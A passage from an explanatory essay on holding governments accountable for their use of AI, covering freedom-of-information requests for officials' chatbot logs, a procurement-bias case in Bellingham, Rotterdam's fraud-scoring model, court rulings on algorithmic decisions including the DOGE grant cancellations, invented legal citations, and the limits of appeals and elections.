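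DSIT's *Response* (11 March 2025) contains seven questions that Kyle asked ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply. The question about small businesses comes closest to policy, and the released text gives no sources for the ten reasons ChatGPT listed. A reporter would have to compare that list with the department's later papers to find out whether it influenced anything.

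The release showed that a minister's chats can count as government records, but slightly different requests from other people produced much less. In its *Response* (2025), DSIT refused a request for all ministers' chatbot records on grounds of cost. Someone else asked for conversations that ministers had held through government email accounts since December 2024, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00220* (2025) records that the department had none. Kyle may have used a private account, or his chats may have been older. The department also decided which of his chats were official, and nobody outside it can check that decision.

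In April 2026 somebody made a request about Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Tech.eu reported that neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both use AI privately. Narayan has used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. In response to a similar request, the Scottish Government said it held no transcripts because its ministers had confirmed they did not use language models for government business.

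These answers may be true, but they rely on ministers to classify their own conversations, and a minister who reads up on a subject privately may later make an official decision about it. Kyle's case also gave his successors a reason to keep chatbots out of official business, or to describe their own chatbot use as personal. Reporters can't tell which of these a minister has done unless someone outside the minister's office checks the account.

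### What American city officials typed

Sanford (2025) asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs while reporting for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS. He received thousands of pages. His article, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, is mainly about Bellingham and Everett because they answered fastest and most fully.

The logs are unusually direct evidence of whether officials check a model's work. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that doesn't exist. It also sorted 29 public comments on Everett's development plan into a group worried about rapid growth, and a member of staff replied that most of them seemed to favour more housing. Officials corrected most of the errors the reporters found in drafts. This is encouraging, but a mistake is easiest to find in a log when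 the user objected to it, since a user who didn't notice it would have carried on without mentioning it.

The most serious case involved a contract for software to bill Bellingham's utility customers. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026), a city employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival bidder, Origin SmartCity, and then for one that would exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". The resulting text went word for word into the official list of 350 requirements, at least 16 of which matched ChatGPT's output. VertexOne won the contract, worth $2.7 million over five years, with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's.

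The wording may not have decided the result, since staff already preferred VertexOne after seeing demonstrations. The logs contain no sign that the employee stood to gain. The mayor said there was more context than the messages showed, but the city opened an independent investigation after the reporters asked about the messages.

Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower, because biased requirements look like technical detail. Here, the evidence came from the chatbot log instead. If the employee had written the same sentences without help, nobody could have inferred the motive from the finished document. A chatbot can make some misconduct easier to prove, provided the city keeps the logs and somebody asks for them.

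Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) examines the ChatGPT transcripts of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that there were 1,974 transcripts. In October 2025, ChatGPT offered Spell a complete ordinance on preventing backflow in water pipes, and he answered "yes" 40 seconds later. He accepted a set of fees in the same way. The council approved the package almost verbatim two weeks later.

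When Transformer asked the city's water superintendent about the fees, he did not recognise a $50 inspection charge and said a $25 annual fee should have been a single payment. He had read the ordinance before it went to the council. Spell insists that every ordinance gets human review, which may well be true, but the review of this one missed an error that the superintendent identified when a reporter asked him about specific fees.

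The same council had passed a ChatGPT-drafted ordinance on data centres in March 2026 and rescinded it two months later, after it emerged that there had been no public hearing. The transcripts came out in November, so they can't have caused the repeal.

### Prompts that reporters can't get

A finished document doesn't show what the official asked the model to do. Joan's caseworker might have typed "summarise this file" or "summarise the reasons to refuse this claim", and either could have produced the summary that left out her phone call. In the first case the model made the mistake, but in the second the caseworker shares the blame. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to the prompts for the same reason it is entitled to know who helped make a policy.

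Some chats cannot be released because they were never saved. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT without logging in, so it had not saved her chats. Washington officials have to keep most records, but Lund considered this work "transitory". She now makes sure to log in. Through the requests to Bellingham and Everett, voters could read chats typed by clerks, but none from any elected official.

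The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) may not give the public access to a chatbot log that only the supplier has. No American federal appeals court has ruled on chatbot histories, according to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* Federal agencies generally have to release only records that they created or obtained and still control. A log in a system the agency runs would probably qualify, but agencies generally don't have to retrieve records from a private company if they never obtained them. An agency could therefore weaken the public's rights, even by accident, by signing a contract that doesn't let it export the conversations.

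Chats are harder to obtain when officials use a personal account. An American court has rejected the idea that work emails are exempt from records law just because they are in a private account, and the same reasoning could cover chats. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information in Britain outside Scotland, states in its guidance for public bodies, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that work prompts are covered and that an authority must search any tool that saves them. But a records officer can't search an account she doesn't know about. Seattle doesn't authorise its staff to use ChatGPT, yet KNKX (2026) obtained logs showing that some had used it.

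Even a saved chat log may be exempt from disclosure. In Pennsylvania, the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' AI chats. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that the governor's office refused, calling the chats personal working notes and internal deliberations, and that the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. The state lets staff use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes most chats part of drafting and therefore probably exempt, so the public is expected to trust the review without seeing what the reviewer started with.

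One argument for the exemption is that officials need to try out bad ideas and might move to private accounts if every clumsy question became public. Agencies could partly address this concern by withholding prompts until a decision is final and then releasing them.

### The queue for appeals

If a British authority refuses a reporter's request, she can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) free of charge. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for freedom of information, told the Procedure Committee in May 2026 that complaints had risen by 16 per cent in the first quarter of the last financial year, 38 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in each of the last two. He was presumably comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, since the annual total rose by 40 per cent, from 7,639 to 10,713. Complaints had previously taken about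 five years to grow by 20 to 25 per cent.

Seddon thinks AI is probably the cause of the surge but says he has no hard evidence. New AI tools came out at about the time it began, and other complaints bodies have had surges too. People who would once have accepted a refusal can now ask a chatbot how to challenge it and get an answer in convincing legal language.

The figures for requests fit this explanation. Ben Worthy, a political scientist at Birkbeck, surveyed the local government officers who handle requests. They estimated that people had used AI for 5 per cent of requests in January 2025 and 11 per cent a year later. If the number written without AI stayed the same, the total grew by about 7 per cent (0.95 ÷ 0.89 = 1.07). The officers were guessing and can't always recognise AI text, but if their estimates are roughly right, most of the extra complaints came from people appealing more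 often, not from extra requests. Cabinet Office officials told the committee that they had noticed no sudden increase in requests.

The ICO used to close about 95 per cent of cases within six months. By May 2026 it took eight months just to assign most new cases, and Seddon expected this to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year. The number of open cases had risen from just under 1,500 to nearly 4,000, which implies that the office closed roughly 8,200 in a year. Seddon expects just under 12,000 new complaints this year. If the office closes 8,200 again, it will have nearly 8,000 open cases, or more than eleven months of work. This estimate does not account for the office's budget, which is slightly smaller in cash terms.

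Complaints about access to government records all join the same queue, so those written with little effort delay more important ones. Writing a complaint used to take an evening and some knowledge of the law, which deterred people who didn't care much about the answer, but also some who cared a lot and didn't know where to begin. A chatbot cuts the work to minutes for the person complaining but not for the case officer, who may have more pages to read and invented legal cases to check. The law treats every requester alike, so a reporter with evidence of 2,000 wrong benefit decisions gets no priority for her job, though the office handling complaints does prioritise a small number of cases.

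The ICO upholds about 55 per cent of complaints at least in part. In those cases an authority has wrongly refused a request or failed to answer it, and the longer queue delays the correction by several months. *Improving FOI and Parliamentary Questions*, by mySociety, a charity that runs a website for making FOI requests, points out that authorities that want to stall know about this delay. Jenna Corderoy, an investigative reporter, told the committee that a case can take about a year to reach a tribunal, by which time the information may no longer be news.

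The new complaints may be valid. If the ICO still upholds about 55 per cent of them when it decides them, chatbots will have helped thousands of people challenge wrongful refusals. It would then be sensible to do as mySociety proposes and give the regulator more money and publish more answers, so that fewer people need to ask.

Officials have reportedly discussed a lower cost limit instead. This would block requests that need long searches, however important the answer. Exposing the fault in Joan's benefit would take a request for every March decision that followed a corrected pay figure, which would be expensive to answer.

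### How reporters rebuilt Rotterdam's fraud model

Chat logs don't help much with a risk score, since no official typed a request that explains it. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, examined a risk-scoring model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The reporters used freedom of information law to obtain the model and its training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations.

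The reporters could then run the model themselves. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' comments, and passed them through 500 decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. The reporters invented typical claimants and changed their details to see how this affected the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the scores. Experts who looked at the city's own test results thought the model did little better than choosing people at random.

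A claimant could not have discovered this from her own letter, because she has only one score and can't see what it would have been if she were a man. The method has limits. The trees combine details, so poor Dutch may raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so it partly reflected old suspicions. The city had suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism, so the reporters explained a system that was no longer in use.

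Testing a language model this way would be harder, because an agency that rents one from a supplier has no model file to hand over. But a reporter who knew the prompt and the version could send the same model two invented case files that differed only in the claimant's name, repeat this a few hundred times and compare the summaries. For this test, the prompts matter as much as Rotterdam's code did.

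### Rob Jetten's AI-written posts

In September 2026 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that AI had written many of Prime Minister Rob Jetten's social media posts, including a commemoration of a plane crash and an apology related to the colonial past. The Economist reported that Jetten was embarrassed but unapologetic and planned to continue.

The exposure therefore informed the public but did not change what he does. Nobody showed that the posts contained mistakes, so there was nothing to correct, and voters can decide for themselves whether they mind. British voters apparently would, since in a poll for The Economist they strongly disapproved of politicians who use AI to write, especially speeches. In Bellingham, by contrast, the reporters had evidence that somebody might have broken a purchasing rule, and the city had to respond.

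Stories about who wrote a text are also much cheaper to produce than stories about whether a government decision was right. A reporter can run a politician's public posts through detection software in an afternoon, while the Rotterdam investigation needed records requests, programmers and a lot of time. An understaffed newsroom will be tempted to produce the first kind of story and treat it as scrutiny of AI.

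### Fewer reporters, with the same tools

The *Local Journalist Index* (2025), by the journalist database company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. At the average rate, a city the size of Kingsland would have between one and two, who would also have to cover its schools, courts and sport. AI didn't cause most of this decline, which began long before ChatGPT, but it lets officials produce more text while fewer people outside government have time to read it.

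Sanford's job depended on a fellowship that Washington State University runs with state money. According to The Newsfeed, his stories led to similar investigations elsewhere in the country, so one reporter can have a large effect. Relying on public money for this check on government is uncomfortable, although the state was funding scrutiny of cities rather than of itself.

Reporters increasingly use language models too. In *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* (2025), the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 56 per cent of about 1,000 British journalists used AI at work at least once a week. The most common use was transcribing interviews, which carries little risk if the reporter keeps the recording. Relying on a model for facts is riskier. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000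 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. Newer models may do better, and answering questions about the news is a different task from searching a file the reporter supplies.

A reporter who checks an ordinance with the model that drafted it may make the same error as the city. But few people could closely read all 1,974 of Spell's chats while doing another job, so a reporter could have a model pick out the ones that mention fees, read those herself and then call the water superintendent. She would miss any that the model failed to pick out, but without the model she might not have read any of the chats.

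## Courts reviewing decisions that rest on model outputs

A reporter can show that a government decision was wrong, but usually only a court or tribunal can make an unwilling agency change it. Joan Pike won at her tribunal without knowing anything about the agency's program, because her bank statement contradicted the figure it produced. If the agency had stopped her payments because of her fraud score, she would have had to challenge the score itself, which no bank statement could have proved wrong.

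To succeed, she would have to learn that the score existed and show that it had harmed her. She would need to know enough about the method to find a fault in it, and she would need a judge willing to examine that fault. The judge would then have to order something that repaired the harm. Most of the rules for such challenges come from five judgments:

| Judgment | Model output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
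| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016 | Score for the risk of reoffending | A judge may consider a score whose method is secret if she gets written warnings about its limits and doesn't let it decide the sentence |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, US District Court for Idaho, 2016 | Care budget for a disabled person | A state that cuts a benefit by formula must explain the cut well enough for the person to contest it, and the formula must be reliable |
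| SyRI, District Court of The Hague, 2020 | Flag for possible fraud | A law that lets the state search linked personal data for fraud must allow people and courts to check the method |
| SCHUFA, Court of Justice of the EU, 2023 | Credit score | Producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2025 | Credit assessment | The person can demand an explanation of how the system used her data, and a court or regulator weighs any claim of trade secrecy |

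SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet are private companies, but the EU data protection law behind both rulings also binds public bodies.

### Finding out about the model and showing harm

Eric Loomis knew about his score because it was in the report the judge read before sentencing him. But the Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants that a language model summarised their interviews, so a lawyer who reads a refusal letter has no reason to ask for the summary. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them and struggle to challenge the resulting decisions, according to Mondaq.

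A claimant also needs standing, meaning a large enough personal stake in the dispute for a court to hear her case. Someone who can't find out whether she has a score can't show that it harmed her.

The SyRI case avoided this problem. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked records from several government databases and flagged people who seemed likely to be committing fraud. The law didn't require the government to tell people they had been flagged. But Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest, so civil rights groups and a trade union federation could challenge the system without finding anyone it had wrongly flagged.

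The government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model, arguing that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew what it looked for. Because of this secrecy, the judges could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. They counted that against the state and held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The ruling stopped the system but did not identify the people whom officials had already investigated because of SyRI.

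### When the supplier claims secrecy

Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and he got six years in prison. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the personal information that went into his score and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

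Loomis could therefore have corrected a wrong date of birth, but he couldn't find out whether the program gave too much weight to age. The warnings that the court required don't solve this, since a judge learns from them that scores can be unreliable but not how far to discount the one in front of her. The rule that a score must not decide the sentence is also hard to enforce, because nobody else can see how much the score influenced the judge, and she may not know herself.

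In the Idaho case, court-ordered disclosure revealed facts about a budget formula that no claimant could have discovered from her own letter. The state used the formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The letters didn't explain why, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. Once the court made the state disclose its method, the claimants' side learned that the state had discarded about two thirds of its past records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest.

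*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a similar case in West Virginia. A supplier's secret algorithm cut the yearly care funds of a 27-year-old woman with severe disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer stay in her family's home. She won her case because the supplier had not disclosed the factors it used or given reasons for her result. Katyal calls the use of trade secrecy to block this kind of scrutiny "information insulation."

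Access to a program's source code isn't always enough to check its results. Teachers in Houston challenged a program that scored them on their pupils' test results. Experts with access to the source code concluded that the teachers still could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. The school district also said that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. A federal judge let the teachers' claim go ahead in 2017, and the district settled a few months later.

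In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that a mathematical formula would not adequately explain the result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed it might be enough, for example that she would have passed with one fewer change of address. If the company claims that explaining the result would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. This compromise stops the company from deciding alone what to disclose, but the customer may have to argue about a method that only the judge has seen.

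Trade secrecy will probably matter less for language models. Joan's lawyer couldn't learn why the summary left out her phone call by looking at the billions of numbers inside a model. The lawyer might find out from the case file, the prompt and the summary, all of which the agency has if it saved them.

### Reasons and the standard of review

An agency can also argue that a model's output was only advice and that a person made the decision. The SCHUFA judgment limits this defence. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, while the bank couldn't explain the score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, so the applicant could hold SCHUFA to the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

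A fraud team that investigates nearly everyone above a threshold might be in the same position as the bank, but a caseworker who reads the whole file and often disagrees with the score would not be. To tell them apart, a court needs to know how often officials depart from the model's output, and usually only the agency can count that.

Much also depends on the kind of court. Joan's tribunal could decide the facts for itself. In judicial review, a judge normally asks only whether the agency acted lawfully and fairly and reached a decision that a reasonable official could have reached. Joan's refusal letter might well pass that test, because it applied the right rule to the figure it gave. The mistake was in the payroll data. If a language model writes more fluent reasons but the facts are no more accurate, a bad decision becomes harder to overturn in judicial review.

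Judges are better at correcting mistakes that are visible in the text of a decision. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post by the Canadian law professor Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, discusses a 2026 ruling in which Quebec's Superior Court quashed an arbitrator's award. All the articles and judgments that the arbitrator relied on were nonexistent. The judge accepted that clerks and colleagues may help draft a decision, but held that the parties were entitled to one made by the arbitrator they had chosen. The award might have survived if the errors had been peripheral.

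This was a private arbitration, but Daly thinks the reasoning would also apply to public tribunals. Although deliberations are normally secret, according to the judgment invented sources or other signs of AI can justify a court asking how the decision-maker used the model and what prompts he typed. A phone call missing from Joan's summary leaves no such sign, so a court would have no reason to ask about the summary.

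### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

Judge McMahon (2026) gave the most detailed ruling so far on a government's use of a language model, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million. Two employees of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, had chosen which grants to cancel.

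The endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE employees, took the grants that the staff had not linked to DEI and pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" without defining DEI, and requested an answer of less than 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and for a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish manuscripts.

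The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. DOGE ignored him and sent the termination letters under his name.

In one version of the letter, the endowment told recipients that it was "repurposing its funding allocations". The letter didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so nobody could have contested the classification from it alone. The evidence came out because the grantees sued and obtained internal records. Spreadsheets from the review became public in March 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

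McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and rejected it because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

She also noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Other courts could test human review the same way, by asking for cases where the reviewer overruled the tool. An accurate tool would also produce few disagreements, but an agency that had checked its outputs should be able to show how it did so.

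The case also weakens the worry that language models' mistakes may differ too much for a class action. ChatGPT's rationales were wrong in many different ways, but McMahon still found a common question, because the officials had used the same process and criteria for everyone, and it didn't matter which answers were accurate. Joan and other claimants could make a similar argument if their agency had told its model to summarise only the reasons for refusing a claim.

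The ruling is less useful against honest mistakes, such as when a caseworker with the legal power to decide a claim trusts an inaccurate summary. Cancelling the grants would have been just as unlawful if ChatGPT had classified every one correctly. DOGE's motive was also unusually easy to prove. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) points out that courts rarely see such clear evidence in constitutional cases. ChatGPT may not have made much difference to the outcome, because the officials also targeted grants simply for dating from the Biden administration and spared only about 40 of those.

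McMahon ordered the government to withdraw all the termination letters and notify every recipient, but she didn't order it to pay anyone immediately. The court had earlier held that only the Court of Federal Claims could order payment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. One claimant said the endowment had required her to take a year's leave to write her book, and that year was over by the time she won, 13 months after the cancellation.

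### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, according to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until 2000, whoever relied on computer evidence had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the change, according to Computer Weekly, and it took effect while the Post Office was installing its Horizon computer system.

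A defendant can rebut the presumption. If she shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it worked, according to the Expert Witness Institute (2025). This was difficult for a subpostmaster, who had to produce the first evidence of a fault but knew the least about the software. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's log of known errors. To get a court to order its release, she had to give a reason to think that it would help her, which was hard to do without having seen it.

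From January to April 2025, the ministry took submissions on the presumption that computer evidence is correct. It wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records. The presumption would probably no longer apply to Horizon's shortfalls, but it would still apply to a text message saved on a phone. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government worried that requiring proof that every device worked properly would slow trials, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents.

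Reformers disagree about what should replace the presumption. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has criticised it for years, told Computer Weekly that he wants experts to write a code of practice for judges and lawyers and update it regularly. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, warned the ministry that reform would need money, for instance to train judges.

The presumption probably still applies. In 2026, after a change of government, the UK Ministry of Justice page was still labelled "closed call for evidence", a label that government websites normally change once a ministry has published its response.

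The rule is the wrong test for language models. A model can run exactly as its developers intended and still write a false sentence, so proof that it was working correctly would not show that a summary was accurate. Under a reformed rule, courts would have to ask whether anyone had compared the summary with the original.

Courts also depend on their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English courts service's computer system that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing. If a document is missing from the court file, a judge can't use it to correct an agency's figure.

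### Judges who rely on models

Judges increase the danger of shared error when they use language models themselves. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders after lawyers on the losing side noticed the errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with made-up quotations and misreported cases. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had blocked parts of a state law in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

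Neither judge explained at first what had caused the errors that lawyers detected. In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked, they revealed that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

A mother asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer cited a case that did not exist and misstated the legal definition of abuse. Her lawyer pointed out both mistakes, but the judge still copied the passage containing them into her ruling, including a missing space in a legal citation. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed the decision and sent the case to a different trial judge. They did not mention AI, so the invented case may have had another origin. The reversal came 17 months after the first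 ruling, a long delay for a child who may have been in danger.

The mother's prompt objection mattered. In March 2026, in a dispute over visits to a dog, another California appeal court upheld an order that relied on nonexistent cases. The losing party's own lawyer had drafted the order for the judge and did not object to the citations until much later, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains that nobody had checked the citations before the judge signed the order. When the losing party objected, the other side insisted in a filing that one of the cases was real and blamed "inadequate database searches" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

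James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that appeal courts should automatically reverse decisions that rest on invented cases, because they can't review reasoning that depends on law that doesn't exist. This rule would protect people who have no lawyer and don't notice that a case is invented. But a lawyer who expected to lose could leave an invented case in a draft order and use it later to reopen the dispute, so courts would probably need to deny automatic reversal to the party that introduced the case.

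In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic boy's treatment without charging fees. He asked ChatGPT several legal questions and included its answers in the judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because Padilla had based the decision on his own legal reasoning and used ChatGPT only afterwards. It held that judges may use AI for support if they disclose this, check the results and do not let it replace their judgement. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines.

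The higher court could examine Padilla's use of ChatGPT because he had printed the questions and answers. When a judge hides her use of AI, reviewers have to wait for an obvious mistake, such as an invented citation. A judge who relies on an AI summary of a benefits file could leave out the same phone call the caseworker did, without making any mistake that would reveal she had used AI.

### Counting invented citations

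Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,522 by 30 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

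The database therefore grew by about 5.3 decisions a day from December to May and 5.0 a day from May to October. This could mean that the problem has stopped accelerating, that judges no longer write about every invented citation, or that Charlotin can't keep up. He doesn't count invented citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings use AI without problems, so the figures can't be used to calculate an error rate.

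Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. About 20 involve others, including judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses.

The database doesn't systematically record who caught the mistakes. In a Delaware case from May 2026, the court found a nonexistent authority, whereas in *H. C. v. Contreras* the opposing lawyer did. A person who sues the government without a lawyer may face an agency with a legal department to check her citations. If the judge relies on an invented case in the agency's favour, the person suing has to spot it herself.

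A court can also throw out a claimant's arguments because of errors introduced by AI. In May 2026, Canada's Federal Court struck out the written submissions of someone who was challenging the immigration minister without a lawyer and had cited six invented cases. The court had good reason not to rely on them, but the minister's decision might still have been wrong.

An invented citation is one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. The growing count is evidence that courts can detect this kind of error, but not that they would notice a real case whose meaning a model had subtly changed, or a fact missing from a summary. Checking also takes time, and judges told Bloomberg that invented citations distract them from the merits of their cases.

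### Whether judicial review can keep up

Katyal argues that courts can adapt to AI by building on an old theory of why they should overrule elected governments. In 1938 the US Supreme Court suggested that judges should usually defer to legislatures but look more closely at laws that harm "discrete and insular minorities", who can't protect themselves by voting. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later developed this into a general theory. Katyal thinks AI creates a similar danger, because systems trained on past data can repeat past discrimination and private suppliers can hide how this happens.

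She wants a reviewer who is independent of the AI system, and proposes quasi-judicial bodies for cases where a lawsuit would be too difficult. As a precedent, she points to the assessments that European law requires before risky uses of personal data. The comparison is weak because the organisation that wants to use the data carries out the assessment itself, whereas a judge has no stake in the result.

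Her theory fits discrimination better than ordinary mistakes. The people whose employers corrected their pay in March are not a minority in Ely's sense, and most of them have never met. Yet they have little more political power than the groups he had in mind, since no party will campaign for them. Courts can help them without finding discrimination, by requiring proper notice and reasons, as they did in Idaho and West Virginia.

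Cost is a more serious objection. The American Civil Liberties Union backed the disability claimants in Idaho, the Houston teachers had their union, and large associations fought SyRI and the grant cancellations. Amato needed Victoria Legal Aid's help to challenge her small Robodebt debt in the Federal Court. Katyal writes that the injustice to the Houston teachers would never have come to light if they hadn't been able to go to court. If so, similar injustices stay hidden where nobody can pay for a case.

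Individual appeals can't keep up with errors made at scale. Suppose that a quarter of the 2,000 people affected each month by the fault in Joan's program suspect a mistake, a tenth of those appeal and four fifths of the appeals succeed:

2,000 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 40

The tribunal corrects 40 decisions, the other 1,960 stand, and the program produces 2,000 more the following month. Even if chatbots helped three times as many people appeal, the tribunal would correct only 120.

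A ruling against the program itself could apply to everyone, but it takes longer. The Idaho claimants sued in January 2012 and won their main judgment in March 2016, 50 months later. At 2,000 errors a month, Joan's agency would have made 100,000 wrong decisions in that time. The judge partly protected the Idaho claimants by ordering the state early on to stop cutting budgets while the case continued. Such interim orders may matter more than the final judgment when a program keeps making the same mistake, but a claimant usually needs good evidence at the start to get one.

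The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed that Britain create an independent AI oversight body that could order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the people affected. It would resemble the quasi-judicial bodies that Katyal suggests. If it could act only on individual complaints, it would correct the 40 decisions faster but still leave the other 1,960 uncorrected. To correct those too, it would need the power to make an agency search its records for everyone affected by the same error, including people who never complained.

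## Elections and the handover of automated systems

A tribunal can correct Joan Pike's payment, but a legal case against the program that caused the mistake takes years and somebody has to pay for it. Voters don't need evidence or a lawyer to vote out a government that leaves a fault in place. But Harari thinks elections alone are not enough, and a rough count of the votes that the fault in Joan's case would change supports him.

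### How many votes a benefits error moves

A voter can punish a government for an error only if she notices the harm, blames somebody on the ballot for it, and cares about it more than about taxes, hospitals and everything else the parties disagree on.

Suppose the fault in Joan's program lasts for a four-year term and wrongs 2,000 new claimants a month, or 96,000 people. Half of them vote. A quarter of those realise that the agency made a mistake, half of that group blame the government rather than their employer, and a fifth of those who blame it change their vote:

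96,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1,200

In a country with 650 constituencies, that is fewer than two votes in each. The shares are invented, but even if all 96,000 people voted on this issue alone, they would average only about 148 per constituency, and some would have opposed the government anyway.

Poor people tend to vote less than rich people, and some of the people harmed can't vote at all. Most asylum applicants, for example, can't vote in British general elections, so they can't punish a minister at the polls for a bad summary of their interview.

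Elections are therefore likely to correct this kind of error only if it angers people it didn't harm. If press coverage changed the vote of one person in 500 among 30 million voters, it would move 60,000 votes, 50 times as many as in the calculation above. Ministers may also act before an election for fear of losing those votes, as they probably did after the television drama about Horizon.

### Whom citizens blame for an algorithm's mistake

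Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voters will blame the software for a mistake, as a minister might hope. Participants read about a fictional mistake, and researchers varied who or what made it.

*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made it or helped an official make it. Blame rose when participants learned how deserving the victims were, so reporters may partly offset this effect by describing the people harmed.

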